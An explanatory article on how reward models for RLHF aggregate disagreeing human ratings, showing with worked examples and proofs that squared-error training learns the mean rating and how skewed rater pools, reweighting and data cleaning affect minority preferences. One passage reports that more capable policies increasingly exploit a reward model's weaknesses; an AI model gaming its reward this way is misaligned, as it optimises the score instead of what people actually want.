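# Why a reward model fitted by squared error learns the average human rating, and what the average hides about minority preferences

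## How human ratings train a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns one number, predicting how people would judge that response. Developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), starts from the observation that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. So developers ask people to judge actual responses and fit a model to the judgments.

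Most raters, also called annotators, are paid. They read a prompt with one or more responses and record their judgments. The developer then takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Training adjusts this model until its numbers fit the recorded judgments. The resulting reward model can score responses that no person has read.

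The last step is to train the policy, which is the AI system itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the standard form that Halpern and colleagues give, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

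Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy writes to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model it started from. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to increase its reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that when $\beta$ is large, even a small gap between the scores of two responses can shift a lot of probability from one to the other.

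Raters take no part in this last step. The reward model's single score replaces their judgments, so anything the score leaves out about those judgments has no effect on the policy.

### Ratings and comparisons

Raters can judge responses in two ways. A rating is a number, usually from 1 to 5, that one person gives one response. A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two responses, with no number given to either.

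For HelpSteer2, a dataset the chip company NVIDIA released in 2024, annotators both rated and compared the same responses. They saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they said which response they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, or they declared both invalid. They could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted to stop them from avoiding a choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* as a companion to the ratings.

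Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. The gap between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A comparison can pick up differences smaller than one step on a five-point scale, but it doesn't record how good either response is. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

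Each form of feedback has its own kind of reward model. With ratings, the developer fits a regression model, usually by squared error. That means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-s_i\big)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ ratings and $r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$ is the model's prediction for the response that received it. A prediction one point off costs 1, and a prediction two points off costs 4. The output is on the raters' own scale, so a score of 3.4 is a predicted rating of 3.4. If several people rate the same response differently, no single prediction can match them all, and the cheapest one is their average.

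With comparisons there is no number to aim at. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y'))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged. A Bradley–Terry score of 3.4 therefore has no meaning on its own and can't be read as a rating.

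### From ratings to written critiques

Some of the leading reward models in 2024 were trained on ratings. NVIDIA used squared error to train its SteerLM regression models to predict all five HelpSteer attributes at once, and it trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on HelpSteer2 ratings. Another group trained ArmoRM on 569,000 samples pooled from several public datasets, with ratings on 19 attributes in total. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and ArmoRM both ranked among the top models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

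Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had both ratings of the same responses and preferences between them, so they could run the first fair comparison of regression and Bradley–Terry models. They started each from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5, and a version that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7. The best model, fitted first to ratings and then to preferences, scored 93.7, and 94.1 after a final adjustment.

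These gaps are small, and the benchmark was weaker than it looked. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped using RewardBench in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a follow-up from the same company. The leading models had scored above 95% on it, and some items revealed the answer through surface features, such as how a maths solution marked its result. The 2024 comparison is decent evidence that regression can perform about as well as the other method when the data match, but it does not show that either is better.

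Lambert describes training on rankings as the common practice, with ratings used as metadata or studied in research. The new HelpSteer3-Preference dataset also consists of comparisons, each with a short written justification. It has over 40,000 samples, each judged by three to five annotators, and drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues used it to train both Bradley–Terry models and generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. The best generative models did somewhat better on two harder benchmarks, scoring 84.2% against 82.4% on RM-Bench and 75.1% against 73.7% on JudgeBench. But each judgment took more than a hundred times as much computing, which the researchers thought made generative models much less practical for RLHF.

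Developers have adopted generative reward models despite the expense. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLHF with one that NVIDIA's researchers trained by the HelpSteer3 method. The reward model analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. In its 2026 technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger model, NVIDIA justifies the expense by explaining that as policies grow more capable, they increasingly exploit the reward model's weaknesses, especially when the reward model is smaller than the policy. NVIDIA therefore trained a larger generative reward model on more data.

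The method has kept changing. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was comparing every response with one fixed response from an outside model and using the mean of several rubric scores to measure quality. A rubric is a written criterion for judging a response. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek went further, dropping conventional reward models altogether and having the policy itself act as the judge, with rubrics to guide it and only a small set of human annotations.

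Anyone building a reward model today is thus more likely to start from comparisons or rubrics than from squared error on ratings. Regression has not disappeared, however. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained one of their models on ArmoRM's rating data in September 2026. They also make a complaint that applies well beyond regression, which is that Bradley–Terry and generative models alike end in a single score for each response. Whichever method produced that score, it has to settle somehow what to do with raters who disagree. Squared error is the case in which one can say exactly how. (The mean in NVIDIA's latest recipe is a different thing, since it runs over criteria and not over people.)

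### Raters who disagree

Human raters often disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) introduced the UPHELD dataset, in which five people independently labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the data points. Unanimity is a strict test, since one dissenter is enough to fail it. Weighted kappa is a less strict measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the HelpSteer2 comparisons, it was 0.489 before any cleaning, although the annotators had detailed guidelines.

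Standard methods treat such conflicts as noise around a judgment that everyone shares. Some surely are noise, but others come from what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) named hidden context, which is any information that affects people's feedback but is not part of the reward model's input. In the paper's notation, the value of a response is $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context. The reward model receives only $a$ and produces one number for it.

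The most important hidden context is who the rater is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Perhaps 80% of the customers come from high-income families, so most say they prefer other content. The company pools the answers anonymously, so the reward model receives each prompt, response and judgment without the rater's income.

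Hidden context can include things other than facts about the rater, such as the instructions raters were given. The AI company Anthropic published a dataset in which raters compared responses by helpfulness in one part and by harmlessness in the other. If someone merges the two parts and drops the label, the instructions become hidden context. Random slips and moods that change with the day of the week also fit the definition.

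A minority here means any group of fewer than half the raters whose ratings differ systematically from the rest. The low-income students are a demographic example, but a minority could also be people who dislike long answers, or the few raters who know a subject well enough to spot a mistake in a fluent reply. Raters who occasionally click the wrong number are not a minority, because their errors aren't systematic. The definition applies to raters rather than users, so a group that is small among the people a company pays to judge responses can be large among the people who use the product.

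### An example with three responses

Suppose everyone in a large pool of raters rates three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. A majority group makes up 80% of the pool and a minority group the other 20%. The reward model's training data includes each prompt, response and rating, but not the rater's group.

The majority gives A a 4, and the minority gives it a 1. B gets a 3 from the majority and a 4 from the minority. Both groups are split on C in the same way, with 60% of each giving it a 3 and 40% giving it a 4.

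| Response | Majority (80% of raters) | Minority (20% of raters) | Mean over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| C | 3 from 60%, 4 from 40% | 3 from 60%, 4 from 40% | 3.4 |

The last column shows the mean rating, with each group weighted by its size. For A the mean is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, and for B it is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. Both groups rate C the same way, so its mean is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 in each group and in the whole pool.

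## Why squared error gives the average rating

A reward model fitted by squared error learns the average ratings in the last column of that table. It scores A and C at 3.4 and B at 3.2, although no rater gave either score to anything. The proof uses only school algebra, but it requires some assumptions about the model and the data, most of which real reward models violate to some degree.

### The proof for one response

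Take a single response and pick a rater at random from the pool. Call that person's rating $S$, the mean of everyone's ratings $m$, and the model's prediction $f$. The gap between prediction and rating splits at the mean, $f-S=(f-m)+(m-S)$, and squaring it gives

$$(f-S)^2=(f-m)^2+2(f-m)(m-S)+(m-S)^2$$

Now average over all raters. $(f-m)^2$ stays as it is, because neither number depends on who the rater is. $2(f-m)(m-S)$ disappears, because the ratings above the mean cancel the ratings below it and $m-S$ averages to zero. The average of $(m-S)^2$ is, by definition, the variance of the ratings. That leaves

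$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-S)^2\big]=(f-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(S)$$

The prediction appears only in $(f-m)^2$, which statisticians call the squared bias. This term is zero at $f=m$ and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the single best prediction. The variance stays the same whatever the model predicts.

For response A, the mean is 3.4 and the variance is 1.44. The table works out the squared error for four possible predictions.

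| Prediction for A | Error for each majority rater (rating 4) | Error for each minority rater (rating 1) | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3.4 | 0.36 | 5.76 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |

A prediction of 4 matches 80% of the raters exactly but misses each minority rater by three points, for a squared error of 9. Lowering the prediction to 3.4 adds 0.36 to the squared error for each majority rater and subtracts 3.24 for each minority rater, so the total falls even though the majority is four times as large. Going below 3.4 raises the total again. The midpoint, 2.5, would be the best prediction if the two groups were the same size.

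### From one response to a whole reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the version for reward models as Proposition A.2 of their paper. They take a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of responses, where $u(a,z)$ is again the value of response $a$ in hidden context $z$. Training picks the function $\hat u$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big(\hat u(a)-u(a,z)\big)^2\right]$$

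and the proposition states that the result is $\hat u(a)=\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$ for every response. To prove it, they move the expectation inside the sum. Each score $\hat u(a)$ then appears in exactly one term, so training can set it without regard to the others. What remains for each response is

$$\hat u(a)^2-2\,\hat u(a)\,\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]+\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)^2]$$

This is a parabola in $\hat u(a)$, and its lowest point is at the mean. If $u(a,z)$ is the rating that person $z$ gives response $a$, the model's score is the mean rating. (Whether a 4 from one person is worth the same as a 4 from another is a separate problem.)

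Statisticians know this result as a property of the conditional expectation, written $\mu(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[S\mid x,y]$. That is the mean rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$ over everyone who might have rated it. Averaging the one-response formula over all prompts and responses in the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-S)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\mu(x,y))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid x,y)\big]$$

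The loss can't fall below the last term. The ratings of A, B and C have variances of 1.44, 0.16 and 0.24. If the three responses are equally common, a perfect model still has a squared error of about 0.61, and a developer who looks only at that figure can't tell whether the error comes from a poor model or from disagreement among raters. The model's scores don't show the disagreement either, since A and C both get 3.4 despite their different variances.

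Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this behaviour a fairly graceful way to handle hidden context. Expected value is well understood and accounts for how strongly each person feels, though it has known problems. In their college-admissions example, regression would give a higher score to a response that mentions the Pell Grant, because the information helps low-income students a great deal and only slightly inconveniences everyone else.

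### Other losses give other summaries

Squared error leads to the mean, but a different loss can lead to a different summary of the same ratings. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which loss leads to which summary. Absolute error, the distance between prediction and rating, leads to the median, which is 4 for A. Predicting 4 gives an average absolute error of 0.6, and predicting 3.4 gives 0.96. If the minority raised its rating of A from 1 to 3, the median would still be 4, but the mean would rise to 3.8. Under absolute error, if more than half the raters agree on a rating, that rating becomes the prediction whatever the other ratings are.

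Training with one loss and testing with another can therefore mislead. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a forecaster who always gave its true mean with a pessimist who predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist did much worse by squared error, 7.61 against 5.07, but slightly better by absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price's median was less than half its mean. A developer who trains a reward model by squared error and then reports its absolute error could make the same mistake, because on response A a model that ignored the minority would look better.

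Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, looks nothing like squared error but leads back to the mean. Rescale the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. For a rescaled rating $t$ and a prediction $q$, the loss is

$$-t\log q-(1-t)\log(1-q)$$

This loss is linear in $t$, so averaging it over raters replaces $t$ with the mean $\bar t$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero then gives $q=\bar t$. For A that is 0.6, or 3.4 on the original scale. This result holds for a model with one output. A model that gives each of the five ratings its own probability can learn the whole distribution of ratings.

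Squared error is a Bregman loss, and so is cross-entropy, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the prediction. Each Bregman loss starts from a convex function $\phi$, one that curves upwards, and measures how far $\phi$ at the rating $s$ lies above the tangent line drawn at the prediction $f$:

$$L(f,s)=\phi(s)-\phi(f)-\phi'(f)(s-f)$$

With $\phi(s)=s^2$ this is $(f-s)^2$. Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) that the conditional expectation is the unique best prediction for every loss in the family. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a loss whose best constant prediction is always the mean must be a Bregman loss. The split into two parts also carries over, with the expected loss of any prediction equal to the expected loss at the mean plus the Bregman loss between the prediction and the mean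 (*A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss*, 2020).

So a developer who swaps squared error for another Bregman loss will still get the average rating. Getting a different summary requires a loss outside that family, such as a lopsided one. If squared error counts four times as much when the prediction is too high as when it is too low, the best prediction is called an expectile, and for A it is 2.5.

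| Loss | Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled ratings | Mean | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Absolute error | Median | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Squared error, four times as costly when too high | Expectile | 2.5 | 3.06 | 3.14 |

For the same ratings, response A ranks first by the median and last by the expectile. A policy trained on the median scores would therefore favor the response that the expectile scores rank lowest.

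Some summaries, however, cannot be produced by any loss on a single score. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. With ratings, it could be the mean rating among the least satisfied fifth of raters. A developer who wants that number has to train the model to predict more than one quantity for each response.

### When the model cannot represent the average

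Proposition A.2 allows $\hat u$ to be any function, but a real reward model has a fixed architecture, and developers often stop training early to keep it from memorising the data. The variance term in the formula is the same for every model, so training still makes $\mathbb{E}[(r(x,y)-\mu(x,y))^2]$ as small as it can. Of the functions the model can represent, the result is the one closest to the average rating, with closeness weighted by how often each kind of prompt and response occurs.

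Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) work this out for linear regression in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. When the true averages don't lie on a straight line, the best line depends on where the inputs fall, so two datasets with the same averages can give different slopes. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the point to regression models in general.

A simple reward model can misjudge how long a response should be. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that people want more concise answers when they ask for a summary than for creative writing. Suppose concise responses average 4 on summaries and 2 on stories, and the model can detect whether a response is concise but not which task it was written for. If 90% of the data is summaries, the model scores every concise response at 3.8, which is 0.2 below the true average for summaries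 and 1.8 above it for stories. With equal numbers of each, the score would be 3.

This would happen even if everyone in the example agreed on every rating. The people who mostly ask for stories would still get poor predictions because their prompts are rare. The choice of loss also matters again, because although Bregman losses all have the same best prediction, a model too limited to produce it will fit the ratings differently under each loss.

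Even a large model depends on which features occur together in its data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labelled pairs of responses by a rule that gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested on new pairs in which the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated data and 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. These were Bradley–Terry models, but the problem comes from the data and would affect regression too.

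### Individual ratings or their mean

A developer can train on every rating separately or first average the ratings of each response. For squared error the two give the same model if the weights are right. Let response $i$ have $n_i$ ratings $s_{ij}$ with mean $\bar s_i$, and let $r_i$ be the model's score. The proof for one response works for a sample just as it does for the whole pool:

$$\sum_{j}(r_i-s_{ij})^2=n_i(r_i-\bar s_i)^2+\sum_{j}(s_{ij}-\bar s_i)^2$$

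The last sum doesn't involve $r_i$, so it has no effect on training. Fitting to individual ratings therefore gives the same result as fitting to each response's mean rating, weighted by $n_i$. If every response has the same number of ratings, the developer can leave out the weights.

If responses have different numbers of ratings, training on their mean ratings without weighting by those numbers can change the result. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two responses, one with five ratings that average 4 and the other with a single rating of 1. It scores both at 21/6 = 3.5 if trained on the individual ratings, but at 2.5 if trained on the unweighted means. A model that could distinguish them would give each its own mean either way.

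The equivalence holds for every Bregman loss but fails for absolute error, where fitting A's individual ratings gives a prediction of 4 and fitting their mean gives 3.4. It also fails if the developer replaces the ratings with the most common one, because A's label would then be 4 and training would not use the minority's ratings. Averaging keeps the minority's effect on the mean but discards the spread, so a developer who later wants to study disagreement will need the individual ratings.

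### When each response has only a few ratings

The proof averages over the whole pool, but most responses get between one and five ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models, and their ratings of the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. The participants wrote their own prompts and mostly rated responses that nobody else saw, so each response usually has one rating.

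With so few ratings, the prediction itself depends on who happened to answer. Call it $\hat f$. Its expected squared error for a new rater has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-S)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f]-m\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)+\mathrm{Var}(S)$$

The expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance of the prediction from one sample of raters to another, and the variance of the ratings. Suppose a model predicts the mean of the $n$ ratings that A received. It has no bias, but its prediction has variance $1.44/n$. The total error is 2.88 with one rating and about 1.73 with five, compared with 1.44 for the true mean. There is also a 33% chance that five random raters include nobody from the minority, in which case all five would give A a 4 and the data would show no disagreement.

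A large network can memorise such small samples, noise included. To do better it has to borrow from similar texts, which lowers the variance and adds some bias. Statisticians have a formula for how much to borrow. The best weight on a response's own mean is

$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its ratings and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true means among similar responses. If $\tau^2$ is 0.25, a response like A with three ratings gets a weight of about a third, and the other two thirds goes to the average of its neighbours. Neural networks don't calculate this weight, but sharing parameters across texts has a similar effect. The borrowing can hurt a minority that objects to something peculiar to A, because the neighbours' ratings dilute the objection.

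Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the formula to people instead of texts, adjusting the scores of a reward model trained on PRISM to each person's way of using the scale. A single adjustment for everyone left a typical error of 25.5 points on the 100-point scale. Separate adjustments reduced it to 23.7 but overfitted people with few ratings. Blending each person's adjustment with the average reduced the error to 23.3 and beat the separate fit for 77% of the 1,394 people. The remaining error is still large. It combines real disagreement, people's own inconsistency and the reward model's mistakes, which can't be separated directly with one rating per response.

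### When the prompt reveals the group

In Proposition A.2, the hidden context has the same distribution for every response, so minority raters are no more likely to judge one response than another. This assumption fails when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, whose expertise leads them both to ask about more specialised topics than other users do and to prefer more technical answers.

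The model still learns a conditional expectation, but the average now runs over the people who would write that prompt. If a share $w$ of them belong to the minority, the score for A is

$$4(1-w)+1\cdot w=4-3w$$

When $w$ is 20%, the minority's share of the pool, the score is 3.4. If a minority rater is twice as likely as a majority rater to write the prompt, $w$ rises to a third and the score falls to 3. If only minority raters write it, the score is that group's rating of 1.

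Prompts carry some information about who wrote them, but the evidence suggests not much. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether people's identities predicted which topics they chose. About 11% of the relationships between identity and topic were statistically significant. Older people talked more about travel and elections, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. But most clusters of similar prompts came from a mixed set of people. One cluster asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. People's preferences still differed when the prompts were the same.

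Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked a strong language model, Kimi K2.6, to guess PRISM participants' demographics from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the largest group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity it scored 68.4, below the baseline's 73.2. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of two smaller models did beat similar baselines, but their accuracy was low. A reward model is therefore likely to stay close to the pool's average on most prompts, at least for demographic minorities. Experts who write in jargon may be much easier to identify.

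A prompt that reveals the writer's group helps a minority only when its members write in their characteristic way. Someone from the minority who asks an ordinary question gets a score close to the pool's average, and someone from the majority who asks a typical minority question gets the minority's score. The model also cannot predict how a group would rate responses to prompts that its members never write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a version with simulated judgments so that every pair had a label for both objectives. They told the models which objective each label followed. When the training data paired each objective only with its own type of prompt, accuracy on the opposite combination was below 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as they added more of the opposite combinations to the training data.

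Their preferred remedy is to assign prompts to raters at random from a representative population. This restores the assumption behind Proposition A.2, and every score is then an average over the same pool. It also removes the advantage a minority had on its own prompts, where A's score would go back up to 3.4.

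## Whose ratings are averaged: recruiting raters, cleaning data and comparing scales

The average in the proof runs over whoever supplied the ratings in the dataset. A developer usually wants a different one, the average over the people who will use the system. If the minority supplies a share $p$ of the ratings, A scores $4-3p$ and B scores $3+p$, so A's lead over B is

$$(4-3p)-(3+p)=1-4p$$

Suppose the minority makes up 20% of users but only 5% of raters. A then scores 3.85 and B 3.05, so A leads by 0.8 instead of the 0.2 it would lead by among users. This can happen even if every rater is careful and the model fits its data perfectly. With a larger minority, raters and users can even rank A and B differently. If 30% of users belonged to the minority, B would lead by 0.2 among users, but a pool with 5% minority raters would still put A ahead by 0.8.

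### Who the raters are

Kirk and colleagues made an unusual effort to recruit varied raters for PRISM, but they describe the resulting pool as English-speaking and skewed towards white, Western and educated people. They found participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies. Its workers outside the US and UK were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers set quotas by country. Even the US and UK samples, which were meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, were somewhat skewed.

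*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the raters behind eight datasets. By its count, 68.5% of PRISM's raters are white. In DICES-990, which has 119 raters from two countries, 22.7% are white and 44.5% are Asian. A developer who switched from one dataset to the other would average the ratings of a very different group of people.

A skewed pool matters only if the groups in it disagree. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models side by side and choose between them. Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth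 among those 55 and over. All three researchers work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in careful sampling, but they released the data for others to check.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found less disagreement. Its 550 raters, mostly from the US and UK, judged which of two actions was better in a described situation, and their choices were consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. So a demographic skew can be harmless for some kinds of question, but a developer has to check its effect on the actual task.

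Kirk and colleagues tested how a skewed panel of raters affects people outside it. They drew random panels of 10 to 100 people, let each panel choose the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited different parts of the population. Small panels chose worse models more often. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better models for the US population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, so a developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the white panels, even though their choices left non-white people worse off.

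Varied raters are also of limited use if the responses they rate are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as secular or traditional ones, and their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four responses sampled from a model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time.

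If no model ever writes response B, the people who would have given it a 4 can't affect the reward model. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. They used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries.

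### Reweighting and its cost

A developer who can't recruit a better pool can give some raters more weight. Survey researchers have long done this, and Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply it to training data. The weight for a rater in group $g$ is

$$w_g=\frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_g$ its share of the raters. In the example, each minority rater gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each majority rater 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Multiplying each squared error by its rater's weight makes the best prediction a weighted mean. For A that is 3.4 again.

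The correction is right on average, but it relies on very few people. If five random raters from the skewed pool judge A, there is a 77% chance that none of them belongs to the minority. All five then give A a 4, so the weighted mean is 4 whatever the weights. If exactly one rater belongs to the minority, the weighted mean is about 2.4. A model that fits each response separately will therefore tend to score A too high or too low. A model that pools many similar responses comes much closer to 3.4, because the errors partly cancel.

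Survey statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 100 raters, five of them from the minority, this comes to 68. As a rule of thumb, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 68 ratings. Developers can reduce the noise by capping the weights, but this adds some bias. With a cap of 2, the effective sample size rises to 93, but the minority then counts as only 11% of the pool and A's lead is 0.56.

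Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried both selection and reweighting on PRISM, with US adults as the target population. They used sortition, the kind of lottery used to choose citizens' assemblies. One version kept only a panel of 145 raters from the original 1,394, chosen to meet quotas on seven attributes such as age, religion and education. The other kept everyone and weighted each rater by their chance of being picked for such a panel. They turned PRISM's scores into comparisons and trained policies on those comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

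An AI judge ranked the policies' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. The panel version beat a policy trained on the full, unweighted pool 61.8% of the time. The weighted version beat it 52.0% of the time, a small but statistically clear gain.

It is harder to explain why the panel version did better than the weighted one. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting gives the same training objective as the panel method does on average over all possible panels, so better representation can't be the whole reason. They drew only one panel, which may have done well by chance, and only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US sample. The result supports correcting for a skewed pool, but it is weak evidence for discarding nine tenths of the data, as the panel version did.

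Weights can also correct for some people rating more responses than others. An ordinary loss averages over ratings, so someone who rates 1,000 responses counts ten times as much as someone who rates 100. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the learned reward was too high for behaviour that suited the majority. Sana and colleagues avoid this by dividing each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that person made.

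A skewed pool of raters is easy to miss in testing. Eckman and colleagues simulated a population in which half the people were quicker than the other half to call a tweet offensive, then trained classifiers on pools with too few of the sensitive half. The classifiers' yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, but their predicted probabilities moved further from the true share of people who would object. Replicating the underrepresented group's labels fixed this for offensive language, though results for the rarer category of hate speech were unstable. Similarly, if one reward model scores response A 0.2 above response B and another scores it 0.8 above, a benchmark that only checks which response scores higher would mark both models correct, even though policy training also depends on the size of the gap.

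All of this requires the developer to know which group each rater belongs to and how large that group is among users. Most preference datasets don't record demographics, and there are no population figures for groups defined by taste, such as people who dislike long answers. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, avoid the need for group labels. They take a small trusted set of judgments and weight each training example by how much it helps the reward model predict that set. With science, mathematics and coding judgments as the trusted set, this reduced the loss on unseen examples by about 15%. In principle, a trusted set collected from representative users could correct a skewed pool in the same way. But if the trusted set leaves out a minority, the method may give that minority's ratings even less weight.

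### What cleaning removes

Developers usually clean ratings before training. Wang and colleagues describe their procedure for HelpSteer2-Preference in detail. Each pair of responses had three to five annotators, whose preferences ran from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is). The researchers then

1. kept the three most similar annotations for each pair, to limit the influence of outliers;
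2. took their mean and rounded it to the nearest whole number;
3. dropped the pair if those three annotations were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of pairs;
4. dropped the pair if the rounded mean was zero, which applied to 22% of the samples.

In their example, removing the outlier −3 from annotations of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leaves −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the researchers discard the pair. They also discard a pair with annotations of −1, −1 and 1, because the average, about −0.3, rounds to zero. Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after they removed outliers and widely spread pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed near-ties.

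Part of that rise is automatic, because the three closest of five numbers will look more consistent than all five, even if people chose them at random. A higher kappa therefore can't show that the discarded annotations were mistakes.

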